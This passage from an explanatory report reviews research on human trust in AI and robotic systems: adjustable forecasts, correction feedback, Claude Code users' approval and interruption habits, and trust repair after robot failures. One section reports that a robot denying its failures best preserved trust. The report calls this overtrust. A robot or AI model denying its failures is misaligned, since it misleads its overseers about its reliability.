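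A company should also measure recovery after handback, meaning how often the system finishes the job without failing again or needing another intervention. If an operator frees a stuck robot and it gets stuck again ten seconds later, the first intervention solved very little. The records should include how much of the job was left at handback, because a robot will seem to recover well if operators always finish the hard part before handing back control.

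### People prefer systems they can adjust

These measurements show how much trust a system deserves, but people's actual trust in it depends partly on whether they can change what it does. Experiments have found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes often switch to human forecasts, even when the algorithm's are better. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, later tested whether letting people adjust the algorithm's forecasts would reduce it.

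In their first study, 288 people predicted how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people could not change the forecasts, 32% chose to use the model. When they could change each one by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did.

The amount of control hardly mattered, as long as people had some. In a second study with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. That rose to 71% when they could move the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and to 68% when they could move them by only 2.

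A third study, with 818 people, tested whether the effect would last after people saw the model's mistakes. Everyone used the model for ten forecasts, but only some could adjust them. Everyone then learned how accurate their forecasts had been and chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of the others. Part of this gap may be because the others had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how inaccurate their own judgement could be.

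Unlimited control made the forecasts worse. In the second round, people who chose to adjust the forecasts freely were off by 20.3 percentiles on average, while those who chose to adjust them by no more than 10 were off by 17.9. The average error was 18.2 for people who left the model alone and 24.5 for people who ignored it. Letting people make small adjustments therefore kept more of them using the model, with little or no loss of accuracy.

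A recent replication confirmed the main result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Among those given the choice, 51.1% chose to use a model when its forecasts were fixed, and 73.9% when they could shift the forecasts by up to 50 bikes. Charts of how the model worked made no significant difference. Even people who saw every forecast and could change it freely were off by 100 bikes on average, compared with about 80 for the model. Many of them therefore still overrated their own judgement. An earlier replication, Cheng and Chouldechova's *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2023), only partly confirmed the benefit of control.

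### Correcting mistakes can lower trust

The models in those experiments did not learn from people's adjustments. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) studied people who believed their corrections were training the system.

In this experiment, 153 people reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds. The researchers had prepared boxes around the human faces, with errors in 18 photographs, but participants thought software had drawn them. One group corrected the boxes and was told the system would learn from this between rounds. A 45-second pause made the story more believable. The other group only marked each result as right or wrong. Within each group, some people saw accuracy rise from 70% to 90%, some saw it fall from 90% to 70%, and for the rest it stayed at 80%.

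People who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, whether or not it improved. The effect was modest and explained about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered the mistakes better because fixing them took more effort than confirming correct results.

The two groups differed in what they did and in what they believed about the system, so either could have caused the effect. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated the two in an experiment with 107 people, reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected the boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed. The paper's abstract says that their trust and their estimates of the system's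 accuracy also fell, but neither was significantly lower. The experiment reused data from 2020 for two of its four groups, so it is not an independent replication.

Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used software that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants also edited the list of five words that had most influenced each decision, but this had no significant effect on trust. In both experiments, people thought the software was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.

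Honeycutt and colleagues think the type of feedback explains the difference. A face is either in a certain place or not, so correcting a box means fixing an obvious mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which words matter most, so editing the list may feel more like teaching the software their own judgment. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and none of the experiments compared both types of feedback on the same task.

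### Why both results can hold

The forecasting studies by Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people would use a model. Participants could choose between the model and their own judgement, and an adjustment changed the forecast that determined their pay. The photograph study by Honeycutt and colleagues measured what people thought of a model they had to use, and correcting it was extra work that brought them no benefit.

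Someone can think less of a system after correcting it and still prefer it to one they cannot correct. For example, a developer who has fixed many of a coding agent's mistakes may rate its accuracy at 70%, but keep using it because the mistakes are easy to fix. If the developer could not edit the agent's code, they might reject the agent even if they rated its accuracy at 90%.

A company that adds a correction button should not assume that greater use means greater trust, or that either is justified. In the bicycle experiment, the option to adjust led more people to use a model that was better than they were. The same option could attract people to a bad model, because they may expect to catch more of its mistakes than they do.

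### What experienced users do

These experiments lasted less than half an hour on average, so they cannot show how people adapt over months. Anthropic's February 2026 study compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions were also more common among experienced users, who interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

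Anthropic sees this as a different way of supervising, not necessarily a loss of oversight. People may be calibrating their trust, learning what the agent does well and saving their attention for the rest. But some of the rise in interruptions may follow from the change in approvals, because people who have turned off approval prompts can no longer refuse a bad action at the prompt and have to interrupt instead. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so new users may have approved actions by hand only because they had not yet changed the settings.

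The tasks may have changed too. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder work, which needs more human input. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, and that the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. These figures track all users over time rather than individuals gaining experience, but they show how quickly the work was shifting.

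The rise in automatic approval could occur even if nobody changed their habits, because users who don't approve automatically may be more likely to quit. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always approve everything automatically and 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 quit before their 750th session and all 20 automatic approvers stay, automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions. The users who reached 750 sessions were certainly unusual, since the study covered only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and reaching 750 sessions in that time meant averaging about five a day.

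Some indirect evidence suggests that inexperienced people give up more easily. When a session ran into trouble, people whom Anthropic's software rated as novices at the task abandoned the session without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. However, someone who abandons one session may keep using Claude Code, and a novice at one task may have used it for months.

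The interruption rate is also a poor measure of how well people catch mistakes. Users added missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed.

Users whose trust is well calibrated would supervise an agent most closely where it is most likely to fail or do serious harm. Data from Anthropic's API, through which other companies use its models, suggests that this doesn't always happen. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One reason may be that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps. A better test of calibration would follow the same people over time and audit a sample of their sessions, to see whether they get better at interrupting runs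 that are going wrong and leaving the others alone.

### How trust falls and recovers

One failure can undo the trust that a success has built. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on two construction tasks. Their average trust score started at 65.3 and rose to 76.5 after the robot delivered material successfully. It fell to 57.0 after a failure, then rose to 65.6 after the robot apologised with a sad face, recovering 44% of the loss. After a failure on the second task, which involved gathering information, trust recovered only 38% of the loss and ended at 61.0. The second recovery may have been weaker because people had already heard one apology, or because the task was different.

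Other experiments suggest that repetition does matter. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises research in which apologies, explanations and promises became less effective as failures accumulated. Trust also fell more sharply when a robot broke a promise than it did after simpler responses. *When Robots Say No* (2025) notes that earlier researchers mostly looked for the response that restores the most trust and focused less on how trust changes over time.

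Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, studied these changes through people's behaviour. While doing another task, participants could send a robot to make a delivery by itself or drive it by hand. The researchers built a statistical model in which trust is a hidden state that can change with the robot's performance and its response to failure, and they inferred that state from people's choices. The estimates matched people's reported trust, and people were more likely to send the robot by itself when trust was high. Long explanations were the most effective way to restore trust after a failure, and denial was the most effective at preventing its loss.

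Denying a failure does not make a robot more reliable, so any trust that denial preserves is likely to be overtrust. Denial may also fail to preserve trust, since *WSM-Aware HRI* describes experiments in which it was sometimes worse than no response. An apology can lead to overtrust too if nobody fixes the fault. Designers should therefore judge a response to failure by whether it makes people's expectations more accurate, even if that means trust stays low for a while.

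How far trust should fall after a failure depends on the system's record. If an operator has seen a robot succeed in 98 of 100 similar jobs, one more failure lowers the success rate only from 98% to 97%. The participants in the construction study had seen one success and then one failure, so a sharp drop in trust was reasonable. A single failure can also justify a large change if it reveals a new danger, such as an agent deleting files it had no permission to touch. After an update, the old record is weaker evidence because it describes a different version.

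### Showing people what the system learned

After a correction, a robot arm could show what it had learned, such as "keep drinks away from electronics". This might increase trust, because research on human groups, cited by Honeycutt and colleagues, found that people trusted decision-makers more when the decision-makers considered their input and less when they ignored it.

The evidence for machines is less encouraging. In the 2020 photograph experiment, people who saw the system's accuracy rise were more confident than those who saw it stay the same that the system had used their corrections properly, but they did not trust the system significantly more. In the 2026 follow-up, telling people that the system was learning had no significant effect on trust. None of these experiments showed people the specific lesson the system took from a correction, so they do not rule out a benefit from doing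 so.

A stronger reason to show the lesson is that people can catch mistakes in it. Someone who pushed the arm away to protect their sleeve could see that the arm had learned a rule about laptops, and correct the rule before it affected other tasks. The display should also show where the rule applies and whether it is already in use. Otherwise, the person might stop watching for a mistake that won't be fixed until the next version of the software.

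A message saying that the system has learned is not enough to justify trust. In the 2026 experiment, people who received such a message tended to believe it, although the system had learned nothing. When asked whether it used their feedback correctly, they gave an average rating of 4.7 out of 7. The arm could instead show a simulation of its new version in the situation where the person stepped in, and in a similar one with a phone in place of the laptop. Researchers could then test whether the simulation helps people predict the arm's next movements more accurately. If it does, it has improved the calibration of their trust, even if that trust falls because the arm has learned less than they assumed.
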